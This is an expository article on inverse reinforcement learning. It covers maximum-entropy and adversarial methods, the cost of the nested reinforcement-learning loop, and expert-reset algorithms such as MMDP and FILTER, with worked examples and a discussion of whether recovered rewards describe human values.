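# Inverse reinforcement learning without an inner reinforcement-learning loop, and what a recovered reward says about human values

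## Recovering a reward from behaviour, and the loop inside the usual method

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the goal behind recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, which is a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a high total over time. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the behaviour. The record may come from taxi drivers, helicopter pilots, shoppers or another machine. The literature calls the source the expert, whether or not it acts well, and calls the recorded sequences of situations and actions demonstrations.

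The usual method guesses a reward, computes the behaviour it would produce, compares that behaviour with the demonstrations, and revises the guess. Computing the behaviour is a full reinforcement-learning problem, which the method has to solve again after every revision. Several families of newer methods avoid some or all of this repeated work. They need different data, save different amounts of computation, and do not all return the same reward. The last difference matters to anyone who hopes to interpret the reward as a description of what a person values.

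Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave three early algorithms for the problem. Two apply when the observer knows how the expert would act in every state, and the third applies to the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing. They also found that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, which is still a difficulty for the field.

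### The parts of the problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which a small invented example can illustrate. Each day a person is in one of two states $s$, unfit or fit, and takes one of two actions $a$, exercise or rest. The person will be fit the next day if they exercise and unfit if they rest, whatever their state today. These rules are the dynamics, written $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$. Every probability in this example is 0 or 1, but most real problems involve chance.

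The person exercises on 20% of unfit days and 60% of fit days. These rates are the person's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy and the dynamics together determine the long-run share of fit days, $p$. It satisfies $p = 0.2(1-p) + 0.6p$, so the person is fit one day in three.

The observer does not see the reward $r(s,a)$, which in this example consists of four numbers, one each for exercising and resting when unfit and when fit. These numbers represent how good or bad each option is on the day itself, apart from its later consequences, and nobody gives them to the person. The discount $\gamma$, a factor between 0 and 1, accounts for later consequences by making a reward count for less with each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward a week away counts for a little under half as much as the same reward today.

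The value of a state is the expected total of discounted future reward from that state onward, and the Q-value is the same total after a given first action:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

If episodes end after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, the sum stops there. The Q-value includes both immediate and future rewards, so exercise may have a low reward on an unfit day and still have a high Q-value, because it leads to a fit day tomorrow.

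*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, given a Markov decision process whose reward is missing. Defining "best explains" requires a theory of how a reward turns into behaviour.

### Why anyone would want the reward

Behavioural cloning is a simpler option for someone who only needs to reproduce the behaviour. It learns the expert's policy by supervised prediction of the expert's actions, without a reward. For the exercising person, this amounts to writing down 20% and 60%.

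One argument for going further is that a reward can describe a task compactly. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example. A driver trades off features such as following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians, and a short list of weights on these features could in principle sum up the whole skill. Abbeel and Ng admitted that, though competent drivers themselves, they could not confidently write down such a list, which made learning it from demonstrations appealing. They cited reinforcement learning's founding assumption that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

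Transfer is probably the stronger argument. Arora and Doshi point out that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies. If the person in the example took a drug that made fitness last two days, the figures of 20% and 60% would no longer predict their behaviour. But one could still work out what they would do from the reward and the new dynamics.

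Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, observe that economists and cognitive scientists often want to analyse the recovered reward itself, whereas machine-learning researchers more commonly treat inverse reinforcement learning as a way to imitate or forecast behaviour. For example, a health economist may want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit when they choose treatments, which a table of their choices doesn't show directly.

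These aims require different things of a method, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm shows. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r = w \cdot \phi$. The expected total reward of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. If the learner's totals match the expert's, the learner earns as much reward as the expert *for every possible* $w$. The algorithm keeps a growing list of policies. In each round it looks for weights on which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, calls a reinforcement-learning solver to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It stops when the margin is small. The output is then about as good as the expert, but Abbeel and Ng note that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward. Good imitation is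 therefore weak evidence of a correct reward, which the arguments from transfer and explanation both require.

### From a reward to behaviour: the softmax choice model

The exercising person fits poorly with the theory that an expert always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Such an expert would mix two actions in the same state only when their Q-values tied, and then any mixture would be equally good. The difference between 20% and 60% would therefore carry no information.

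Most current work uses the softmax choice model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. One way to derive it is to give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus is the entropy of the policy in the current state, $H(q) = -\sum_a q_a \log q_a$, where $q_a$ is the probability of action $a$. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. In each state the agent then solves

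$$V(s) = \max_{q} \Big\{ \sum_a q_a\, Q(s,a) + H(q) \Big\}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\eta$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives $Q(s,a) - \log q_a - 1 - \eta = 0$. So $q_a$ is a constant times $\exp Q(s,a)$, and the constant must be one over the sum of the exponentials. Putting this $q$ back into the maximum leaves exactly the logarithm of that sum. The whole model comes down to three equations:

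$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right],$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a),$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

The first two are the soft Bellman equations. They are "soft" because a log-sum-exp replaces the ordinary maximum over actions. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one about 73% of the time, and the state's value is 2.31 instead of the 2 it would have under an ordinary maximum. In this model, $Q$ and $V$ include the entropy bonuses the agent expects to collect later.

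To solve the equations for a known reward, start from any guess at $Q$, compute $V$ from it, use $V$ to compute a new $Q$, and repeat. This procedure is soft value iteration. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$, so the procedure converges and there is only one solution. Each reward therefore implies exactly one policy. (The converse fails, which is the difficulty that Ng and Russell ran into.)

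Economists reach the same equations from a different picture of the person, in a tradition that goes back to Rust's model of 1987. In this picture, the person always picks the best option, but each option also gets a random boost that day, such as from a good mood or bad weather, that the observer cannot see. If the boosts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, then the chance that an action comes out on top is again $\exp Q$ divided by the sum of the exponentials. Kang proves that, with the boosts centred on zero and on the matching scale, the two models share all their equations. No amount of data on states and actions can therefore show whether the person likes variety or makes random slips, or instead never errs and responds to things the observer cannot see.

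### One round of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from whole paths instead of single choices. They described each path by its feature counts, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and took the reward to be a weighted sum of features with weights $\theta$. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preference beyond what matching those counts requires. In that distribution, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

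When the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting, the softmax policy produces exactly this distribution. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. If a model applies the exponential rule to ordinary, best-case Q-values, the two options at the first junction tie, so the lone route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Under the soft equations, the shared stretch is worth $\log 2$ more because two good routes remain open from it, so each route gets a third.

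When the dynamics are random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation of the path model that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains what goes wrong when this assumption fails. The approximate model can give a path high probability merely because it ends well, even when getting there took luck, so it predicts an agent that seeks out risk. Ziebart's later work fixes this by counting only the entropy of the actions, given what the agent knows when it acts. That version leads to the three equations above, and most later methods build on it.

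A round of the method then runs as follows.

1. Guess the weights $\theta$, and with them a reward for every state and action.
2. Run soft value iteration to convergence and read off the policy $\pi_\theta$.
3. Run that policy forward through the dynamics to find how often it would meet each feature, and subtract these counts from the counts in the demonstrations.
4. Move the weights a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the difference, and go back to step 2.

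In symbols, the adjustment is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \left( \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] \right).$$

Step 2 is the inner loop, a long computation that finds a good policy for the current reward guess. The outer loop repeats all the steps, adjusting the guess until the two sets of counts agree.

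In the first round of the exercise example, each of the four state-action pairs has its own feature, so the weights are the rewards, and all four start at zero. The Q-values are all equal, so the inner loop returns a policy that exercises half the time in either state, and over a long run each pair takes up 25% of the days. In the person's record, resting while unfit takes up 53% of days, exercising while fit 20%, and each of the other two pairs 13%. The adjustment therefore raises the reward for resting while unfit and lowers the other three. The reward for exercising while fit falls because fit days are rare, even though this person usually exercises on them. The rewards mean very little after one round, and begin to mean something only once the inner loop has computed, many times over, how each change of reward alters the days that follow.

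The same procedure can also be viewed as maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer show that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the adjustment points in the direction that most increases this likelihood under the softmax model. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves the corresponding result for the two optimization problems as wholes, that each is the dual of the other. The likelihood view has the practical advantage that it still makes sense when a neural network replaces the weighted sum.

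Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their road network had more than 300,000 states and 900,000 actions, and even in this first application they reduced the inner computation by considering only a smaller class of reasonably good paths. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.7% for the best rival learning method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gain over the rival is small but statistically significant. The test measured route prediction on the same roads, so it leaves open whether the learned weights for turns and road types match the drivers' own preferences.

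### The same method as a game

Swamy and colleagues, who use the terms inner loop and outer loop, recast the procedure as a game between two players. The players are optimization routines. One chooses a policy $\pi$ and the other chooses a reward $f$ from some allowed set:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{f} \; J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f).$$

Here $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The reward player looks for a reward on which the expert does much better than the learner, and the policy player changes the policy to close the gap. If no allowed reward leaves a gap, the learner does as well as the expert under the true reward, provided the true reward is in the allowed set. As with Abbeel and Ng, the guarantee concerns the policy.

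In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the reward player changes the reward in small steps, and the policy player fully optimizes the policy after each one. In other methods, the policy player moves in small steps and the reward player fully optimizes the reward after each one. Swamy and colleagues put generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known instance of the game, in this second group. In their idealized versions of both schemes, the policy player still solves a full reinforcement-learning problem in every round.

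Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, borrowed the design from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces samples and another learns to tell them from real data. In GAIL the reward player is a classifier, the discriminator $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a pair of state and action came from the learner and not from the expert. In the notation of *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016), the objective is

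$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\log(1 - D(s,a))\right] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The discriminator maximises this quantity and the policy minimises it, so $-\log D$ acts as the reward, while $\lambda$ sets the weight of an entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon wanted the policy, not the reward. Once the learner matches the expert perfectly, the optimal discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so the reward is constant and gives no information about the expert's goal.

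### What "without the inner loop" can mean

Researchers attach phrases like "without reinforcement learning" or "without an inner loop" to procedures that have rather little in common.

Despite their paper's title, Swamy and colleagues keep both loops and make the inner policy search easier. Their algorithms use expert resets, which means that training episodes start in states taken from the demonstrations. Because the learner starts in states the expert usually visits, it does not have to explore the whole environment to find reward.

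A different approach merges the two loops. An algorithm can revise the reward after only partly improving the policy, or it can search over Q-values alone. The soft Bellman equations make the second option possible because a table of Q-values determines both the policy, through $\pi = \exp(Q - V)$, and the reward, through $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Since the Q-values are the only unknown, the algorithm doesn't have to solve a separate policy problem inside the reward problem.

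One can also recover a reward without optimizing any policy, by estimating the expert's policy directly from the demonstrations and then using the softmax equations backwards to compute a reward. Kang counts the 1993 approach of the economists Hotz and Miller among the classical methods of this sort. For the exercising person, there is nothing left to estimate, since 20% and 60% are the policy. The method doesn't have to solve the control problem because it assumes the person has already solved it.

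## What the inner loop costs, and how to choose a way around it

In the two-state exercise example, a computer can run the inner loop in a fraction of a second. Each pass of soft value iteration cuts the largest error in the four Q-values by at least a tenth, so about 200 passes reduce it a billionfold. The inner loop becomes a serious burden when the learner does not know the dynamics and has to find out by trial where the reward is.

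### A tree with one rewarded leaf

Swamy and colleagues prove how bad this can get. Write $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the number of actions and $T$ for the horizon. For both versions of the game, the one that fully optimizes the policy in each round and the one that fully optimizes the reward, there are problems in which

$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r) < \tfrac{1}{2} V_{\max} \quad \text{requires} \quad \Omega\big(|\mathcal{A}|^{T}\big) \ \text{interactions},$$

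where $V_{\max}$ is the total reward of the best policy. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". So even a learner that may fall short of the expert by almost half the achievable reward needs a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the horizon.

The proof uses a tree, which is easiest to picture with two actions, left and right. An episode starts at the root, makes $T$ choices and ends at a leaf. The expert always turns left. The reward player may choose any reward that is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. Every other path earns zero, even one that differs by a single turn, so the learner has to try leaves until it finds the right one. A tree of depth 20 has 1,048,576 leaves, and a tree of depth 40 has about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand episodes a second, a simulator would take about 17 minutes to try every leaf of the smaller tree and about 35 years for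 the larger one. If the reward player then picks another leaf, the search starts again. Averaging all the past rewards, as the other version of the game does, doesn't help, because some leaves may have been picked more often than others and the learner still has to visit them all to find the best.

A single demonstration already shows the expert turning left at every branching, and behavioural cloning would copy those turns without any search. Swamy and colleagues call the standard approach counter-intuitive because it turns the relatively easy problem of imitation into repeatedly solving a hard reinforcement-learning problem. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out that the inner loop searches for the best policy under the current reward guess, although the game only requires the learner to do as well as the expert under that guess. The best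 policy for a partly learned reward may be very different from the expert's, so the learner can use most of its interactions on behaviour that doesn't help it imitate.

The bound is a worst case. A reward that rises gradually on the way to the goal guides the learner and makes the search much shorter. The bound is also on the number of trials, so it does not apply to a planner that already has a map of the tree. Such a planner could trace the path back from the rewarded leaf in 20 steps.

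### Moving targets and long training runs

Exploration is more of a burden because the learner often has to start over. Ren and colleagues show why with a four-leaf tree. The expert's leaf always carries some reward, and the reward player can place a bonus on any one of the other three. Once the learner finds the bonus, the reward player moves it to a neighbouring leaf, since that makes the learner look worse than the expert. The best path is now different, so the learner must search the whole tree again. Ren and colleagues also saw signs of this in a GAIL-style method. During the first 100,000 interactions, the reward player kept finding new differences between learner and expert and widened the measured gap, even though the learner was slowly improving.

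Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, add that this kind of training relies on brittle approximations and is very sensitive to hyperparameters. These are settings, such as step sizes, that a researcher fixes before training. Tuning them takes more runs, each with its own inner loops.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the running times of nine methods on six simulated tasks. On a kitchen task with a robot arm, maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning took 18.4 hours, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (a descendant of GAIL) took 9.6, and the fastest competing method took 3.3. The paper's own method, which has no loop between reward and policy, took 1.9 hours, including the time to train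 the model it starts from.

The table shows how many hours each method took to use up the same budget of steps, not how long it took to reach a reward of a given quality. The maximum-likelihood method was the slowest on all six tasks even though it already merges the two loops, so removing the nested structure does not by itself make a run short. The loop-free method also returns a reward but no policy, so the researchers had to train a policy afterwards to test that reward on the maze and kitchen tasks.

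### Where the loop is affordable

With few states and known dynamics, there is little reason to avoid the nested loop. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, compare their method with twelve earlier ones from economics and machine learning. Rust's nested method of 1987, the economists' version of the two loops, is one of the few guaranteed to find the best-fitting reward. Its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ observations, so four times the data halves the error. But it can handle far fewer than the $20^{10}$ states (about ten trillion) that Kang and colleagues require to call a method scalable.

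The loop is also cheap when a formula replaces the search. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the state and the action, and the reward is a negative quadratic. Suppose an action $a$ moves a position $x$ to $x + a$, and the reward is $-(q x^2 + a^2)$ with an unknown weight $q$ on being away from zero. Without discounting, the value of a state is $-k x^2$, where $k$ is the positive solution of

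$$k^2 = q\,(k + 1),$$

and the best action is $-\frac{k}{1+k}\,x$. For $q = 1$ this means moving 62% of the way back to zero at each step. Each new guess at $q$ costs the inner loop one quadratic equation. With many dimensions the equation becomes a matrix equation, which standard software solves quickly. Swamy and colleagues likewise name procedures for computing optimal controllers, along with highly optimized planners, as the cases in which the inner loop is efficient.

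Route planning is the best-known case of a fast planner, and *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) tackled it at a larger scale than any earlier published work. The road network had 200 million states, one for each road segment, and the training data contained 110 million recorded trips. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, most of them separate adjustments for each permitted turn between road segments. Training the worldwide version took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, spread over a large cluster.

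They kept the planner inside the loop and made it cheaper in several ways:

- They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each in parallel.
- They gave soft value iteration a better starting point. It normally begins with information at the destination only and spreads it outward one segment at a time. Barnes and colleagues began with the reward of the single best route from every segment, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, computes quickly. Training ran 16% faster and was no less accurate.
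- They used the softmax model for only part of each trip. Their algorithm treats the traveller as making softmax choices for a fixed number of steps and as following the single best route from there on. Ten steps gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than the full softmax model.
- They compressed the network by merging segments that have only one exit and splitting junctions that have many, which made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on accuracy.

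Barnes and colleagues compared their learned reward with a baseline that chose the fastest predicted route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the baseline reproduced 42.8% of held-out trips exactly and the learned reward reproduced 49.6%, which they report as a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, where they had no worldwide data, the gain was 24.1%. Little of this improvement came from the new algorithm, which beat the next-best inverse method by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers. They also used a lenient significance threshold of 0.122. The size of the reward model mattered much more. In nine test cities, the same algorithm matched 45.5% of driving routes with a simple weighted sum of features and 50.3% with the largest model.

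Some of those 360 million parameters reflect errors in the map rather than drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a popular road as private because it had a gate, though the gate never closes. The model learned a large positive adjustment for the gated segment, which cancelled the error. That adjustment doesn't mean drivers like gates, and Barnes and colleagues warn that the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users prefer.

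They had a practical reason to want a reward rather than a policy. A reward needs one number per turn, which Google can compute in advance and pass to a fast route search. A policy must account for the destination, and a table for every pair of segment and destination would have about $4 \times 10^{16}$ rows. But the method depends on dynamics that are known and, in this model, deterministic. Most problems have no equivalent of Dijkstra's algorithm, so the choice is among methods that avoid the inner loop or reduce its computation.

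### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on the aim. If the aim is to imitate the expert, behavioural cloning is worth trying first. Swamy and colleagues note that with 25 demonstrations cloning matches the expert on their simulated walking and running tasks, so they had to replace some of the actions with random ones to make the tasks hard enough for a comparison. Cloning struggles when an early mistake takes the learner into situations the demonstrations don't cover. Its loss can then grow with the square of the horizon, and a method that lets the learner practise in the environment may be worth the extra training.

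*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that someone who only wants to compare policies in the same environment can use the logarithm of the cloned policy as the reward, provided the softmax model holds. For the exercising person, this reward is $\log 0.2 = -1.61$ for exercising and $\log 0.8 = -0.22$ for resting on an unfit day, and $-0.51$ for exercising and $-0.92$ for resting on a fit day. Starting unfit, exercising every day has a discounted total of $-6.2$ and resting every day has $-2.2$, so resting comes out ahead by 4.0. Any other reward that produces the same 20% and 60% chances of exercising gives the same difference, though the two totals may change.

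That agreement ends when the dynamics or the discount change. Kang and colleagues give the example of predicting what people will do after a company redesigns its recommendation system. This prediction requires a normalization, an added condition such as "resting has reward zero" that picks out one reward. Reading the reward as a description of the person also requires a normalization, along with a reason to believe that condition. The calculation returns a reward for any policy that gives every action some probability, even if the person did not choose the way the softmax model assumes.

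The choice of method depends partly on whether the recordings include actions or only states. Cloning and the methods that begin by estimating the expert's policy need the actions. Sometimes one can infer the actions from the states, as with GPS traces, where two successive road segments show which turn the driver took. Otherwise, the remaining option is to match the states the expert visits, usually with a reward that depends only on the state. Chen, Zou and colleagues include f-IRL, a method of this type, among those that merge the loops.

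The choice also depends on the simulator, if there is one. Expert resets need a simulator that can begin an episode in any recorded state. Many simulators can do this, but Swamy and colleagues see no clear way to do it in the real world. If every episode has to begin at the usual starting point, Ren and colleagues' alternative is to mix the expert's data into the learner's training, which has weaker guarantees. A simulator also suits the methods that merge the loops, and the choice among these again depends on the aim. The versions that learn only Q-values take less computation, but Q-values combine the reward with the dynamics. Ren and colleagues give the example of demonstrations from cars whose wheels grip the road differently. The drivers may share a reward, but their Q-values will differ, so a method that learns an explicit reward is safer.

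If there is no simulator, the last question is whether there are recordings of behaviour other than the expert's. Demonstrations alone give little information about actions the expert rarely takes, and if the expert is nearly deterministic, those actions have tiny probabilities whose logarithms are hard to estimate. The diffusion-based method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues timed uses a second set of recordings from a reference policy. Records of outcomes can help even if the actions weren't recorded. For instance, a hospital's past results under standard care can supply the normalization.

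The table matches these answers to the four families of methods.

| Family | When it fits | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the learner from the expert's states | Imitation, where cloning drifts off course | Demonstrations with actions; a simulator that can start in recorded states | A policy about as good as the expert's; the reward is a by-product |
| Merge the reward loop and the policy loop | A simulator with a fixed start; some versions work from states alone or offline | Demonstrations; a simulator, or recorded transitions for the offline versions | A policy with an explicit reward, or Q-values that imply one |
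| Estimate the policy first, then compute the reward | No simulator; prediction after a change, or interpretation | Recorded states, actions and next states; good coverage of the actions; a discount and a normalization | The one reward that satisfies the normalization |
| Read the reward from a diffusion policy or a language model | No simulator; a generative model of the behaviour exists or is easy to train | The trained model; for the diffusion method, also recordings from a reference policy | A reward, but no newly trained policy |

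## Starting the learner from the expert's states

The learner in the tree may need a million trials because every episode starts at the root. Swamy and colleagues use expert resets, which start episodes from states the expert visited, so the learner can practise the end of a task before it can get there itself.

Suppose the reward in the tree of depth 20 with two actions is at the expert's leaf. The learner starts at the last branching on the expert's path and tries each turn once, which shows that left leads to the reward. It then starts one branching higher, keeps the last turn fixed at left, and finds the correct new turn in two more trials. Working back to the root this way takes 40 trials.

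Reinforcement-learning researchers showed in the early 2000s that a learner needs to explore far less if it can start from states that a good policy often visits. In inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrations supply these states, which are often unavailable in ordinary reinforcement learning because there is no good policy to take them from.

### Training backwards from the last step

In the example above, the learner knew the reward. Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP) applies the same idea when the reward is unknown. It trains a separate policy for each of the $T$ steps of an episode, from last to first. For step $t$, it does the following.

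1. Start an episode in a state that the expert visited at step $t$.
2. Take one action at random.
3. Follow the policies already trained for the later steps until the episode ends, and record what happened.
4. After many such episodes, choose the policy for step $t$ by solving a small version of the game between policy and reward.

In symbols, the last item is

$$\pi_t = \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{f} \frac{1}{T}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_E}\big[F_t(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[F_t(s,a)\big] \Big).$$

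The states $s$ are drawn from those the expert visits at step $t$, and $F_t(s,a)$ is the expected total of the reward $f$ from that step onward if the learner takes action $a$ and then follows the later policies. The game therefore compares the expert's action with the learner's in the same state, with the same policies followed afterward. The learner chooses only the action at step $t$, which turns a search over whole paths into something close to classification.

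Because the action is random, the algorithm can use one batch of episodes to score every candidate policy. For each candidate, it uses only the episodes in which the random action matches the candidate's choice, and gives them more weight to compensate for the episodes it leaves out.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, MMDP brings the error at step $t$ below $\epsilon$ after at most

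$$O\left( \log\left(\frac{|\Pi|\,|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}\right) \frac{T^3 |\mathcal{A}|^2}{\epsilon^2} \right)$$

interactions, where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{F}|$ are the numbers of policies and rewards under consideration. The powers come from a standard sampling argument. An episode's total is at most about $T$ in size, and the extra weight can multiply it by $|\mathcal{A}|$. Estimating an average of such quantities to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $(T|\mathcal{A}|/\epsilon)^2$ episodes, each up to $T$ steps long. The logarithm is the cost of making the estimate accurate for every pair of policy and reward at once.

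With two actions, the main terms compare with the exponential bound for the ordinary method as follows.

| Horizon $T$ | Paths in the tree, $2^T$ | $T^3\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert^2$ | The same divided by $\epsilon^2$, for $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 32,000 | 3.2 million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 256,000 | 25.6 million |

Doubling the horizon multiplies MMDP's figure by 8 and the number of paths by about a million. But at horizon 20, the $1/\epsilon^2$ term alone puts the guarantee above the number of interactions needed to try every leaf. The logarithm raises it further. The tree has $2^T$ policies and $2^T$ rewards, so for $\delta = 0.05$ the log term is about 31 at horizon 20 and 58 at horizon 40. MMDP also has to repeat this sampling at each of its $T$ steps. Ignoring the constant hidden in the $O$, the total is about 2 billion interactions at horizon 20, far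 more than brute force, and about 60 billion at horizon 40, roughly an eighteenth of brute force. These are upper limits, and an easy problem can need far fewer interactions, as the 40 trials in the example show. Still, at short horizons the constants and the $1/\epsilon^2$ term can outweigh the whole gain.

### One policy for all the steps

For an episode of 1,000 steps, MMDP would have to train 1,000 policies. No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM) trains a single policy that the learner uses at every step. Each round goes like this:

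1. Pick a time at random, start in a state that the expert visited at that time, take one random action, and follow the current policy to the end. Do this many times.
2. Run the current policy from the ordinary start as well, and choose the reward on which the expert outscores it by the most.
3. Score the recorded episodes with this reward and add them to the records of all earlier rounds.
4. Update the policy to favour the actions with high totals across the whole collection.

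Using the whole collection keeps the policy from fitting only the latest reward. An updating rule is "no-regret" if its average performance over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The per-round bound on interactions is the same as MMDP's, but the number of rounds depends on the problem. For many problems, the average error over $N$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

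NRMM is essentially GAIL with expert resets. It still runs ordinary episodes in item 2 because comparing whole episodes is less noisy. If rewards at different steps vary independently, the variance of that comparison grows in proportion to the horizon, while the variance of a comparison between episodes that start midway grows with the horizon squared.

### The price of starting elsewhere

Both methods come with the guarantee

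$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \bar\epsilon\, T^2,$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the average training error. For the ordinary method the corresponding limit is $\bar\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}\, T$, with an error measured on episodes that begin at the ordinary start. Swamy and colleagues show that the square is unavoidable in the worst case, using a cliff.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and a wrong action on the first step sends the learner over the cliff, where it loses a point on every step. The learner makes this mistake 10% of the time and otherwise copies the expert perfectly, so it loses about 10 points per episode. If training uses the ordinary start, the average error is 0.1 per step, which multiplied by 100 steps gives the loss of 10. With random expert starts, only about one training episode in 100 begins at the first step, and the learner makes no mistakes in the others. The average error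 is then 0.001, which has to be multiplied by $100^2$ to give the same 10 points. The policy is equally bad in both cases, but its measured training error is 100 times smaller with expert resets.

Training each step to an error of $1/T$ keeps the loss proportional to the horizon $T$. The bound on interactions per step then grows as $T^5$ instead of $T^3$, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

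Behavioural cloning has the same quadratic worst case and needs no simulator, so MMDP needs some other advantage to justify using one. Swamy and colleagues illustrate such an advantage with three rows of squares. At every step the learner can move up a row, move down a row or stay in its row, and the goal is to remain in the top two rows. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose MMDP has trained the policies for every step after the first, and the policy for step 2 mistakenly moves down 10% of the time, while all the later policies stay in their current row.

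Cloning would go straight on the first step because the expert does. In a 100-step episode this loses an average of 9.9 points, since one learner in ten slips into the bottom row and stays there for the remaining 99 steps. MMDP tests the first action together with the flawed policy that follows it. Its trial episodes show that moving up first is safer, because a slip then lands in the middle row and loses no points. MMDP can therefore distinguish a mistake that ruins the rest of the episode from a harmless one, while cloning treats every departure from the expert alike.

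The example depends on which rewards the reward player can choose. If it could also reward the middle row for its own sake, moving up would count as a failure to match the expert, giving MMDP an incentive to go straight. Neither method helps if every path leads past a cliff that the learner can't come back from.

### Mixing the two kinds of start

In practice, Swamy and colleagues recommend FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets), which starts each episode in an expert state with probability $\alpha$ and in the ordinary way otherwise. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives NRMM, and $\alpha = 0$ is in effect the ordinary method. One can keep $\alpha$ fixed or lower it during training. Lowering it lets the learner first find a decent policy quickly, then correct the errors that appear only when episodes start in the ordinary way.

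The guarantee for FILTER is the smaller of the two limits:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \min\big(\bar\epsilon\, T^2,\; \bar\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}\, T\big).$$

This result is weaker than it looks because it does not establish how small either error will be for a given $\alpha$. Good performance on a mixture of starts does not easily give a useful bound on the error for either kind of start alone, and Swamy and colleagues found it difficult to prove anything stronger.

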